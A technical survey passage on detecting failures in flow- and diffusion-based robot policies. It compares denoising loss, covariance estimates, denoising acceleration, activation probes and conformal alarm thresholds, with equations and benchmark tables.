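The two methods performed similarly. Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on flow policies for four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg. They ran each task in familiar conditions and with a camera that moved up 10 centimetres partway through the rollout. They measured accuracy in two ways, which gave 16 comparisons. logpZO was among the best three scores in 11 of them, RND in 10 and STAC in 9.

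The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy. Those scores were picked separately for each setting after the results were known, so a single score chosen in advance would probably do worse. logpZO has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 0.04 seconds per time step on an Nvidia A6000, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 samples.

Tests on a real two-armed robot showed the usual weakness of novelty detectors, which is that they raise alarms in unfamiliar conditions even when the robot succeeds. In one test, the robot folded a crumpled towel while an unfamiliar blue spatula lay nearby, and it succeeded in 58% of 50 rollouts. When the alarm thresholds were set using only familiar conditions, most detectors did worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every successful rollout.

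Xu and colleagues reply that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be reasonable for some users, but it changes what the alarm has to predict. They also found that the learned scores sometimes relied less on the images than on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open.

### Adding noise to the action and removing it again

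*Diff-DAgger* goes back to the action and measures how well the policy can denoise its own output. It builds on DAgger, a training procedure in which an expert corrects the robot in the situations that its own policy leads to. Here the robot decides when to ask for help:

1. Generate a chunk for the current observation.
2. Add random noise to it 512 times, at varying strengths.
3. Run the network on each noisy version and average the squared prediction errors, exactly as in training.
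4. Compare this denoising loss with the losses on the training data. If it is above a high percentile, usually the 99th, for one or two steps in a row, the expert takes over and finishes the task.

After a set number of interventions, the policy trains again with the new demonstrations included.

In simulation, *Diff-DAgger* compared the denoising loss with the variance of actions across five policies, in 100 rollouts per task. The policies succeeded about half the time. In the pushing task, one expert turned a T-shaped block clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

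| Task | Denoising loss, failures caught | Denoising loss, false alarms | Ensemble, failures caught | Ensemble, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88% | 23% | 81% | 69% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% | 8% | 100% | 89% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% | 48% | 29% | 10% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 18% | 22% | 73% |

With two experts, the ensemble missed most failures, probably because its variance was already high in the training data, which raised the threshold. The denoising loss caught every failure, but its false alarm rate rose from 8% to 48%. How much of that rise came from the second expert is unclear, because the threshold also changed from the 99th percentile to the 90th.

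There is a theoretical reason to suspect the second expert, though. For flow matching, adding noise to a chunk a gives a point x, and the best possible prediction from x heads for m(x, s), the mean of all the chunks that the sample could still become. The squared error is then

$$\frac{\lVert a-m(x,s)\rVert^2}{(1-s)^2}$$

Near s = 0, the noise hides which route the chunk takes, so m lies between the routes, and even a perfect network makes a large error. Averaged evenly over s, the loss is highest for the safe policy, which has two good routes, at about 1.1. It is about 0.79 for the policy with no clear route and about 0.08 for the one that aims at the obstacle.

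Results may be better in practice, because the training data also contain forks, so the threshold partly allows for them, and because an unfamiliar scene adds ordinary network error to the ideal loss. Giving more weight to the late steps, where the route is already clear, would also help.

The tests by Agia and colleagues fit this account fairly well. They added noise of randomly chosen strengths to 256 sampled chunks and summed the loss over the rollout. This score came close to STAC on box closing but fell behind on Push-T, where the robot has more valid options. On box closing, the score was 94% accurate, detecting every failure but raising false alarms in 9% of successes.

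Two more elaborate versions did worse on box closing. Fully denoising each noisy chunk and comparing the result with the original took more computation but caught only 37% of failures. Computing the loss with the previous observation to check consistency raised false alarms in 63% of the successes with unfamiliar boxes.

### Covariance from the slope of the velocity field

The variance of the chunks that a sample could still become is also available without adding noise to anything. It follows from how the velocity changes when the sample moves slightly. Let C(x, s) be the covariance of those possible endpoints, and m(x, s) their mean as before. The derivation has three steps:

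1. For a known endpoint x_1, the half-denoised point x is Gaussian around s·x_1 with a standard deviation of 1 − s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of x_1 given x is proportional to p(x_1)·exp(−‖x − s·x_1‖²/(2(1−s)²)).
2. Moving x slightly in one direction gives more weight to the endpoints that lie that way, so the mean follows. Differentiating gives ∂m/∂x = C·s/(1−s)².
3. The velocity is (m − x)/(1 − s), so its Jacobian is J = (∂m/∂x − I)/(1 − s), where I is the identity matrix. Substituting the second step and rearranging gives

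$$C(x,s) = \frac{(1-s)^2}{s}\big[I+(1-s)J\big]$$

If only one endpoint is possible, the mean never moves, J equals −I/(1−s), and the covariance is zero.

A standard normal target provides a check on the formula. At s = 0.5, the mean endpoint is x itself, so the velocity is zero everywhere and J = 0. The formula then gives a variance of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The target and the noisy observation carry equal information, so combining them halves the variance from 1 to 0.5.

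The sum of the diagonal entries of C depends only on the divergence and known factors. *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) shows that the lowest achievable flow-matching loss at a given point depends on the same divergence. Likelihood, denoising loss and the covariance C are therefore closely related, although they weight the denoising steps differently.

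The weighting matters a great deal when there are several valid routes. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) uses the divergence to decide how many actions a robot should execute before replanning. It splits the total spread of sampled actions into two parts, the uncertainty that remains at a given partly denoised point and the variation between the mean endpoints of different denoising paths. As denoising proceeds and each sample settles on a route, the spread caused by the choice of route moves from the first part to the second.

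The table shows the average remaining variance for the three policies.

| s | Two good routes | No clear route | Straight at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.077 | 0.0024 |

At s = 0, the remaining variance equals the total variance and ranks the first two policies in the wrong order. By s = 0.75, nearly every sample's route is settled, and the policy with no clear route has the highest score. In theory, measuring the covariance late in denoising largely solves the problem of valid alternatives. It doesn't help with a single route that is harmlessly wide, and the policy that drives into the obstacle still looks the safest.

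A real network may not be accurate enough for this calculation. For the narrow routes at s = 0.75, J is about −3.88, so the term in brackets is a small difference between two much larger numbers. A 1% error in J changes the variance by a third.

### Computing the covariance or learning it

*Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (Lv, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity to trained models, using 64 random vectors to estimate the diagonal of J. The paper tests this method on small photographs and brain scans, not on robots. On the photographs, the rank correlation between the total variance and the model's reconstruction error rose from 0.68 at s = 0.3 to 0.97 at s = 0.9. With an ensemble of five models, the correlation never exceeded 0.42.

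The correlation of 0.97 mainly confirms that the formula works on a trained network, because the expected squared reconstruction error is by definition the remaining variance. This makes it weaker evidence for an alarm than it sounds. It does suggest that late readings can be accurate, which matters for the argument about routes.

The computation took 9.2 seconds per image. A robot's action chunk should take less time because it has far fewer numbers than an image, but 64 derivative computations are still a lot compared with the four or ten network runs that produce the chunk.

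Lv and colleagues emphasise models that go from noise to a finished sample in one step, for which they evaluate the formula at s = 0.01. They note that as s approaches zero, the exact answer approaches the covariance of the whole data distribution. For a robot policy, that would be the total variance of the actions, the first row of the table. The estimate is also sensitive to errors in J at s = 0.01. The factor in front of the brackets is 98 there, so an error of 0.01 in J shifts a variance by about 1. Trained networks sometimes give negative totals, which Lv and colleagues set to zero.

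Another way to get the variance is to train the network to output it, as Lou and colleagues do with the variance head of LM-X. For each action dimension, the network predicts a velocity v̄ and the logarithm of a variance, ρ, and training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\rho}(\bar v-u)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\rho$$

where u is the velocity from the demonstration. A high ρ makes errors cheaper but carries a penalty of its own, so the best choice is a variance equal to the average squared error at that point. With perfect training, this is the corresponding diagonal entry of C divided by (1−s)². The variance head and the Jacobian therefore estimate the same quantity.

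To get from velocities to actions, LM-X updates the variance q of each dimension at every denoising step of length δ:

$$q \leftarrow q + \delta^2 e^{\rho} + 2\delta\,\text{Cov}(x,v)$$

The last term accounts for how the velocity field squeezes or stretches the uncertainty accumulated so far. Estimating it requires Hutchinson-style derivative computations again, and the method discards correlations between dimensions.

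Lou and colleagues report that pretraining on more than 20,000 hours of robot data improved the signal. The area under the precision–recall curve for spotting high-error actions (1 is perfect) rose from 0.49 to 0.59, and the average warning before a failure grew from 0.93 to 1.54 seconds. Both comparisons are between versions of LM-X, so they support pretraining but don't show that variance heads work better than sampling.

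In the image tests by Lv and colleagues, a variance head modeled on the earlier method UA-Flow reached rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.86, a little below the closed formula at every point. It took 15 hours to train but only 0.018 seconds to run. For a robot that has to act several times a second, that speed may well justify the training time and slightly lower correlations.

### Denoising acceleration

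Rao and colleagues wanted a signal with no extra training and no extra network runs. They noticed that if every draw of noise leads to the same chunk, each denoising path is a straight line at constant speed. Their July 2026 method, denoising acceleration, measures how much the velocity changes along the way. For the first p denoising steps, with velocities v_0 to v_{p−1}, the score is

$$\text{accel}_p = \frac{p\sum_{t=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_t-v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

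The algorithm is short:

1. Draw one noise sample and denoise it as usual, keeping the velocity from each step.
2. Add up the sizes of the changes between consecutive velocities.
3. Divide by the average speed, so that long and short paths are comparable.

The policy already computes all these velocities. In the detection tests, Rao and colleagues rescaled each action dimension, left out the final denoising step, and scored only the actions the robot would execute.

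To test whether the score measures spread, they sampled many action chunks for the same observation and took the largest distance between any two. The table gives the rank correlation between that distance and the acceleration. The first number in each cell uses the whole path, and the second uses whichever number of initial steps worked best. D3IL is a simulated task in which an arm moves past six obstacles to a finish line.

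| Policy | D3IL | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.68 |
| SmolVLA | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.82 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.59 |
| VLA-JEPA | – | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.59 |

One denoising path recovers a good part of the ranking that would otherwise take many samples, though how much depends on the policy and the benchmark. Stopping early usually helps because the effect of spread on acceleration grows like 1/(1−s)³, which inflates the last steps and their numerical errors. But the best stopping point varied from three steps out of ten to the full path, and finding it requires the resampling that the method is supposed to replace.

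The correlations show that acceleration is a cheap stand-in for spread. They say nothing about whether the spread is dangerous. Rao and colleagues prove that the path changes velocity exactly when the mean endpoint it is heading for moves:

$$v'(s) = \frac{1}{1-s}\,\frac{d}{ds}\,m(x(s),s)$$

The mean endpoint moves when a sample settles into one of two valid routes, as in the first worked example. The scores below are for the three policies with the same starting noise of 0.8 and the same four steps.

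| Policy | Denoising acceleration |
|---|---|
| Two good routes | 2.8 |
| No clear route | 1.3 |
| Straight at the obstacle | 0.02 |

This is the same wrong order that variance gives. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that acceleration can't distinguish one broad cluster from two separate modes with the same covariance, at least when the spread is small. Their strongest correlation came from D3IL, where the robot can take several valid routes past the obstacles, and acceleration was high at the points where the robot had to choose between them.

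For unfamiliar scenes, the case is empirical. The theory covers aleatoric variation, which is the variation of actions for a given observation. Rao and colleagues observed in their plots that paths also bend when a network extrapolates, but this doesn't follow from the theorems.

Harmless bending also appeared in a test on a real two-armed robot sorting medical supplies. In 89% of successful rollouts, the second chunk's acceleration was above the 99th percentile of the scores from later in those rollouts. The robot was just leaving its starting position. Rao and colleagues dropped the first three chunks of every rollout to avoid this.

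The same robot's arms have separate action dimensions, so each arm can have its own acceleration score. When an operator covered the left wrist camera partway through a task, the left arm largely stalled, and its score rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095. An alarm that added up unusually high scores sounded for the left arm 1.2 seconds after the camera was covered, and for the right arm 15 seconds later. In a simulated kitchen, the acceleration jumped when a pitcher slipped out of the gripper.

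### Failures with a straight path

In one simulated kitchen, a policy instructed to turn off a burner turned on a different one. The acceleration stayed low throughout. Rao and colleagues conclude that the policy was confident in its choice and that sampling more actions would probably not have fixed the error.

Acceleration also missed failures in tasks that need precision, such as pressing a small microwave button or fitting a lid on a blender. An error of a few millimetres can ruin these tasks, but it bends the denoising path no more than ordinary variation does. A third kind of miss can occur because only one path is used. If the policy could go either left or right but the starting noise has no left–right component, the path can be perfectly straight. The policy draws new noise at each call, so this is unlikely to last.

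The false alarms were often rollouts in which the robot dropped an object and picked it up again, or paused to find something out of view. Rao and colleagues argue that the alarm was right in these cases and that the simulator's success label was too crude. Their argument has some merit if the aim is to find moments of trouble. But if the aim is to decide whether to stop the robot, these are still false alarms, because the robot recovered without help.

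Acceleration caught more failures on average across the whole test than any of its rivals, so the burner case shouldn't be taken as typical. But the case is hard for nearly every method described so far. If the policy reaches for the wrong burner on every draw, the action has a high likelihood, the denoising loss is small and the covariance is close to zero. The kitchen may also look familiar, in which case logpZO wouldn't flag the failure either. Rao and colleagues trace the mistake to the vision-language part of the model, which misread the instruction before denoising began, so any sign of the mistake would have to come from the activations in that part.

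## Training a probe on the policy's internal representations

The policy that turned on the wrong burner made its error before denoising began, so its sampled actions could all agree and still be wrong. A probe is a small network that checks for such errors at that earlier stage. It takes the policy's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an action, and outputs a failure score. Engineers train it on past rollouts with known outcomes.

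The activations probably hold more information than the samples. The action head computes each chunk from the activations, random noise and often the robot's joint positions, and many different activations can lead to the same narrow set of chunks. For example, if the gripper closes on nothing and the arm continues toward the basket, the samples may all show the same movement while the activations still differ from those for a full gripper. But the policy only learned to imitate demonstrations, so it may not represent a missed grasp or a misread instruction in a form that a small probe can detect.

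The direct evidence for this hypothesis is limited. In two examples from *SAFE*, OpenVLA and the π0 reimplementation missed a grasp but continued to the placing movement, and the probe raised an alarm both times, on tasks outside its training set. These are selected cases, and *SAFE* does not report how far the samples spread at those moments. There is even less evidence for misread instructions. Podolinsky and colleagues found that GR00T N1.7 acted on the wrong object in 37% of its failures on LIBERO-X, a benchmark that makes the LIBERO tasks less familiar in several ways, but their main detection scores combine all types of failure.

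### How SAFE works

*SAFE* uses activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into action tokens or velocities. In π0, that layer produces a separate vector for every action in the chunk at every denoising step, and *SAFE* reduces these vectors to one embedding, e_t. It tries the first vector, the last, the average, and the first and last joined together, and keeps whichever works best on held-out rollouts of the training tasks.

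Every step of a failed rollout gets the label y = 1, and every step of a successful one gets y = 0. The probe comes in two versions. The MLP version is a two-layer network g that looks at each step separately and adds up its outputs:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma(g(e_\tau)), \qquad L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i\Big[y_i\sum_t (t-s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t\Big]$$

Here σ squeezes each output to between 0 and 1, and i runs over rollouts. The LSTM version uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and ordinary cross-entropy:

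$$s_t = \sigma(\text{LSTM}(e_{1:t})), \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i\sum_t\big[y_i\ln s_t + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_t)\big]$$

Both losses also weight failures and successes to make up for unequal numbers.

The two scores mean different things. Cross-entropy is lowest when s_t equals the probability of failure given everything so far, in an evenly weighted mix of failures and successes. The MLP loss is linear in each output, so the best output is 1 if similar steps came mostly from failures and 0 otherwise. The MLP's score is therefore roughly a count of the steps that resemble those seen mostly in failures.

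The MLP loss also gives the most weight to the start of the rollout, because the output at step 1 is part of every later total. In a rollout of 100 steps, the first output counts 100 times as much as the last. This may be one reason the MLP version flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after a single step.

The probe is cheap. Training usually takes less than a minute, and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

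The idea for the design came from t-SNE plots of π0-FAST's embeddings from LIBERO-10. t-SNE reduces high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together. Failed rollouts from different tasks ended up in one region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the embedding stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved in. t-SNE had no access to the outcomes, so it did not learn the grouping from labels.

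The zone doesn't exist for every policy. OpenVLA's failures formed many small clusters, mostly from rollouts in which the robot froze. For π0-FAST on a real arm, failures and successes were hard to tell apart in the plot. The zone was clear in simulation because π0-FAST mostly failed there by swinging the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view, which produced similar images whatever the task.

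### Distances between embeddings

If failures really do occupy their own region, a trained probe may be unnecessary. The simplest alternative stores embeddings from successful rollouts and measures the average distance from a new embedding to its k nearest neighbours. Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored points with their mean μ and covariance Σ:

$$d(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)}$$

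Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for less in directions where successful rollouts also vary a lot.

Random network distillation (RND), which appeared in earlier comparisons, avoids storing points or fitting a covariance. Here it trains a network f to match the output of a fixed random network r on embeddings from successful rollouts. The score for an embedding e is the squared error, ‖f(e) − r(e)‖². Because r's outputs are arbitrary, f can match them only near embeddings it was trained on.

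In this form none of these scores needs a failed rollout, but they share the usual weakness of novelty detectors. *SAFE* tested modified versions, which compute each score twice and subtract:

$$s_t = d(e_t, E_\text{success}) - d(e_t, E_\text{failure})$$

This score is high when a step looks more like past failures than past successes. It no longer penalises every unfamiliar scene, but it requires failed rollouts, so results for these versions are little evidence of how well label-free monitoring works.

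Nearest-neighbour scoring can also take a lot of memory and computing time. With the LIBERO-X data, Podolinsky and colleagues had to keep 3 gigabytes of embeddings in memory, and each score took 13 milliseconds on a GPU or 369 on a CPU. Their own probe needed 27 megabytes and took less than a millisecond per score on either.

### Which steps to label as failure

Labelling a whole rollout as a failure is convenient because it requires recording only the outcome. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) raises a typical objection, that the label also covers steps the robot performed well. For example, a robot may pick up a carrot successfully and fail only when placing it in a bowl.

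This is an error only if the alarm is meant to detect that something has already gone wrong, in which case many of the labels are false. If the alarm is meant to predict whether the rollout will eventually fail, the label is correct at every step, and a probe trained with cross-entropy learns how often rollouts that begin this way fail.

Podolinsky and colleagues introduced VLA-TuG, a probe designed to warn of a failure before it begins. It reads activations from the vision-language backbone instead of the action layers, at layer 18 of π0.5 or layer 16 of GR00T N1.7. At each policy call, it averages the activations separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM processes the sequence of vectors, and small networks on top of it output a failure score and the type of failure. A third output, used only in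 training, has to match a text description of what the robot is doing.

The training data consist of 3,180 simulated rollouts, about half of them failures. Gemini labeled each failure's onset and type from video. In failed rollouts, VLA-TuG labels every step up to the onset as a failure and leaves out later steps. The reasoning is that later steps teach a probe to recognize a failed rollout, not to predict one.

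The researchers trained the same probe with four labelling rules. The table gives the area under the early-detection curve for each rule. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that picked rollouts at random and raised the alarm immediately would score 20.

| Steps labelled as failure | LIBERO-X, seen tasks | LIBERO-X, unseen skills | LIBERO-10 with π0.5, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset | 68 | 39 | 48 |
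| Last 2.4 seconds before the onset | 46 | 26 | 45 |
| The whole rollout | 52 | 22 | 52 |
| Last 2.4 seconds before the onset and everything after it | 31 | 17 | 50 |

The first and third rows give the fairest comparison because they treat the steps before the onset identically. Adding the later steps nearly halved the score on unseen LIBERO-X skills but made no clear difference on LIBERO-10, where results varied by 11 to 21 points between splits.

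The timing of the failures may explain this. By the published averages, failures began about 12 seconds into a LIBERO-X rollout, and the few failed rollouts that ran out of time lasted 60 seconds. If the other failed rollouts ran as long, around four-fifths of their steps came after the onset of failure, so whole-rollout labels trained the LIBERO-X probe mostly to recognise robots that had already failed. The share was smaller on LIBERO-10, where failures began about 11 seconds into 26-second rollouts.

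Predicting the type of failure worked less well. LIBERO-X had seven classes after rare types were merged, so chance accuracy is 14%. At its first alarm on unseen tasks, VLA-TuG predicted the right type 20–26% of the time, averaged over classes, and had it among its top three predictions 56–60% of the time. On the real robot, its top prediction was barely better than chance for unseen tasks (22% against 20%). Training it to predict failure types didn't consistently improve detection either.

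In FailureSpot, Ma and colleagues use the opposite window, labelling every step from the onset onward as a failure. If the robot recovers and succeeds, they label only the steps between the mistake and the recovery. Their measure gives credit for recognising bad steps, while the VLA-TuG measure counts only early alarms, so each set of labels suits its own measure and neither result shows that the other window is wrong.

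Marking failure onsets by hand is slow, so FailureSpot begins with automatic labels. It gives a step a high value if consecutive plans disagree or the actions are large, and trains a probe on the policy's activations to predict that value. A person then labels, step by step, the rollouts where the probe's predictions are least certain, and FailureSpot trains the probe further on those labels. Hand labeling was limited to 15% of the rollouts, at most 23 per policy.

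When trained only on the automatic labels for π0, the MLP version of the probe had an ROC-AUC of 31 (out of 100) for individual steps on unseen tasks, so it tended to rate good steps as worse than bad ones. π0 often fails by repeating the same missed grasp, so its plans stay consistent and its movements are not unusually large. After further training on the human labels, the ROC-AUC rose to 91, compared with 80 when the first stage used whole-rollout labels instead of automatic ones. The automatic labels apparently taught the probe to pick out relevant behaviour, and the human labels then corrected which behaviour it treated as bad.

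*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tries to avoid using step labels. One part of its loss compares the most suspicious step of a failed rollout with the most suspicious step of a successful one. Another part pushes apart the scores before and after the onset of failure, which the method must infer.

Temporal-difference training keeps the question "will this rollout fail?" but changes how the answer reaches the early steps. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) treats the chance of success as a value function, the quantity that reinforcement learning uses to estimate future reward. In the basic version of the idea, only the last step trains on the outcome, and every earlier step trains on the prediction for the step after it:

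$$s_t \leftarrow s_{t+1}, \qquad s_T \leftarrow y$$

Suppose one rollout starts from an odd position, reaches the ordinary state of holding a pot, and later fails. In the data, 100 other rollouts reached that state, and 10 of them failed. With whole-rollout labels, the odd position appears to lead to failure 100% of the time. Temporal-difference training gives it the same risk as the pot-holding state, 11 in 101, which is a more sensible estimate given a single example.

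The practical benefit of temporal-difference training is uncertain. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to both versions of SAFE and measured early detection on unseen tasks. Detection improved in five of eight comparisons, by at most 5 points, and worsened in the other three, by more than 10 points in two of them.

### When a probe learns the task instead of the failure

Tasks differ a lot in difficulty, so a probe can score well by identifying the task instead of detecting signs of failure. OpenVLA succeeds in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. On an equal number of rollouts of each, a probe that detected only whether the stove was present would reach an ROC-AUC of 0.84, but it would be useless on a new task.

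Balancing successes and failures within each task doesn't remove the problem. *SAFE* used 30 successes and 30 failures of each task in its real-robot test, so recognising the task didn't help predict the outcome. The MLP version's score still fell from 87 on seen tasks to 64 on unseen ones, probably because the signs of failure also differ between tasks. A cloth that stays folded looks nothing like a block that has fallen off another block, and a probe with thousands of inputs and a few hundred rollouts can learn each case separately.

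In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make probes less dependent on the scene and the wording. They ran the policy again with distracting objects on the table or a reworded instruction, and added those rollouts to the data used to train the probe and set its threshold. Because the task stayed the same, training on these rollouts should make the probe less sensitive to the changes.

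The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. Averaged over many thresholds, it rose from 0.71 to 0.75 with π0 in simulation and from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 on a real arm. More varied data seem to help, but they didn't make the real-arm probe useful, since an alarm in every rollout would have scored 0.73.

Training data with enough failures is also hard to collect. At π0.5's failure rate of 3.4% on LIBERO, collecting 100 failures takes about 2,900 rollouts. To get more failures, Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half of their LIBERO-10 rollouts, but failures caused by a blocked camera may not resemble those in normal use.

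A probe also needs access to the policy's activations, which the owner of a closed model may not provide. It works only for the policy it was trained on. *SAFE* needed separate probes even for two versions of the same π0 reimplementation, because training on different robots had given them different internal features.

### A probe that reads only actions

ActProbe keeps the training but gives up the activations. Huang and colleagues argue that activations mix the look of the scene with the behaviour of the policy, and that a small probe can't easily separate them. Their detector reads two numbers from each new chunk. The consistency error is the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of the new chunk and the previous one. With H actions per chunk, h executed and D numbers per action, it is

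$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-h)D}\sum_{j=1}^{H-h}\big\lVert a^{\text{old}}_{h+j}-a^{\text{new}}_{j}\big\rVert^2$$

The action size is the length of the whole chunk as one vector:

$$\text{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{H}\lVert a^{\text{new}}_j\rVert^2}$$

The consistency error is similar to STAC-Single, the one-sample comparison of plans. The main difference is that ActProbe learns how the error relates to failure. A small LSTM takes both numbers as input at each call and can learn, for example, that a single jump between plans matters less than repeated jumps. ActProbe is trained on whole-rollout labels, so it still needs failed rollouts.

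ActProbe can work with a closed model as long as the model's actions are available. It can also transfer between policies. A version trained on GR00T scored between 58 and 70 on π0.5 without retraining, depending on the kind of kitchen task. These scores are modest, but a probe on activations couldn't be transferred this way, because the same activation value means something different in each network.

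However, ActProbe doesn't take the scene as input. A smooth reach for the wrong mug has a small consistency error and a normal action size, so ActProbe can't detect the mistake from either number.

ActProbe can also use task shortcuts, because it receives the elapsed time and a numerical encoding of the instruction. When Huang and colleagues swapped in an instruction from a different kind of task while testing GR00T on coffee-making, the score fell from 82 to 40. A version that never received instructions scored 63. Much of the detector's performance there came from information about which task the robot was doing. Using this information may be legitimate, since a large movement can be normal in one task and alarming in another, but it means the result depends less purely on behaviour than the two formulas suggest.

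### What sparse features reveal

An operator can't tell from a failure score what the probe has detected. To find out, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few reusable features, in this case 64 out of 2,048. Individual features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

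They ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10 and, for each feature, looked at the 30 rollouts in which it was most active. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 failed. Its activity rose sharply when the arm stalled next to an object, typically a moka pot it had reached but couldn't move. Feature 1578 was most active while the robot carried an object to a basket, and 28 of its 30 rollouts succeeded.

Some of these numbers may partly reflect how hard the task is. The policy succeeded in only 12% of rollouts on the two-pot task, so a feature that merely detected those pots would have about 26 failures among its top 30 rollouts. Feature 480 is more convincing because its top rollouts came from four different tasks.

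Rogers and colleagues also tested whether a warning would come early enough to be useful. They restored saved simulator states from failed rollouts, reran the policy from each, and defined the point of no return as the moment after which it succeeded in no more than about a tenth of attempts. Before that point, a simple classifier on the sparse features distinguished failures from successes with an ROC-AUC of 0.71. With a cautious threshold, it caught only 33% of failures in time and gave false alarms in 14% of successes. A more sensitive threshold raised those rates to 88% and 64%.

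The answer to the question in the paper's title is less clear. The features come from the first layer of the language model, averaged over the image tokens, so they mostly describe what the camera shows. The baseline also ignores which task the robot is doing, even though success rates vary widely between tasks. A separate network given the same video might have done equally well.

### Whether the policy "knows"

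A probe can predict failure because the policy encodes that its plan isn't working, or because the scene resembles scenes from past failures. Either produces a good score on familiar tasks, but a probe that relies on resemblance may miss a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) came closer to separating the two. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to pick out the last steps before a failure, and tested it only on steps from failed rollouts. Recognising a hard task or the black rectangle doesn't help the probe on this test, because both are present throughout a failed rollout.

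The probe reached an ROC-AUC of 0.972, while the variance of the policy's actions under small changes to the image scored 0.496, no better than guessing. This is the best evidence so far that activations can contain warning signs that the actions don't.

The test still allows a different shortcut, because steps just before a failure come late in the rollout. A probe that tracked elapsed time or task progress could score well without detecting anything wrong. The training and test rollouts also shared tasks, starting positions and random seed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same probe's score dropped to 0.689. It had learned something beyond the black rectangle, but much of its accuracy didn't carry over to the shifted images. Mahato and Ren say their score shows only that the information can be read from the activations, and that they never altered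 the activations to see whether the policy uses it.

A stricter test would hold the scene fixed. Restarting the policy many times from one saved state, as Rogers and colleagues did, produces successes and failures that begin with the same image and the same elapsed time. If a probe could separate the two before they looked different, it would be responding to something in the policy. To test for misread instructions, the robot could reach for the same mug under two instructions, one asking for that mug and the other for a different one. The camera images would be almost identical, so the probe would have to compare the instruction with the movement to tell which reach was wrong.

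## Setting the alarm threshold

Most of the scores described so far have no natural scale. A denoising acceleration of 0.09 or an entropy of 16 bits means little until an engineer knows what the same policy produces when all goes well. The usual way to turn a score into an alarm therefore starts from successful rollouts:

1. Collect successes under the conditions in which the robot will work, and keep them apart from any rollouts used to train the monitor.
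2. Compute the score at every policy call and, if useful, combine it with the scores from earlier calls.
3. Record the highest value that each successful rollout reaches.
4. Choose a threshold that few of these peaks exceed.
5. On the working robot, sound the alarm the first time the combined score passes the threshold.

### Fifty successful rollouts

Split conformal calibration gives the fourth step an exact rule. With M peaks and a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

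$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 rollouts and a 10% target, 51 × 0.9 is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest peak. Rao and colleagues set their thresholds this way.

Suppose the robot completes one more successful rollout, and all 51 are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new rollout's peak score is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%, however the scores are distributed.

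Calibration requires one number per rollout. Agia and colleagues calibrate on whole rollouts because the steps within a rollout depend on one another. If an engineer instead set the threshold at the 90th percentile of all the individual scores, each call would have a 10% chance of triggering the alarm. If the calls were independent, 79% of successful rollouts would trigger it within 15 calls. Scores in a real rollout are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still far above 10%.

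Stricter targets need more calibration rollouts. With ten rollouts and a 5% target, 11 × 0.95 is 10.45, which rounds up to 11, so the threshold would have to be the 11th smallest of ten peaks. No such peak exists, so only an infinite threshold keeps the guarantee. With 19 rollouts, 20 × 0.95 is 19, and the threshold is the highest peak. A 10% target needs at least nine rollouts, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

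Several real-robot tests fall short of this. Agia and colleagues set the threshold for their chair-pushing robot at the 95th percentile of ten rollouts, which can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 9%. Rao and colleagues had eight successes for their two-armed robot, which can guarantee 11% at best. Römer and colleagues, who introduced FIPER in 2025, averaged their results over ten target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, but for their two real tasks, with ten calibration rollouts each, only the 10% target has a finite conformal threshold. This doesn't make the reported detection rates wrong, but the nominal false alarm rates are unproven.

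Even with enough rollouts, the 10% false alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. A particular set of 50 rollouts may happen to have unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too low. If no scores are tied, the true false alarm rate varies between calibration sets of this size with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. It exceeds 10% for 43% of sets and 15% for 11%.

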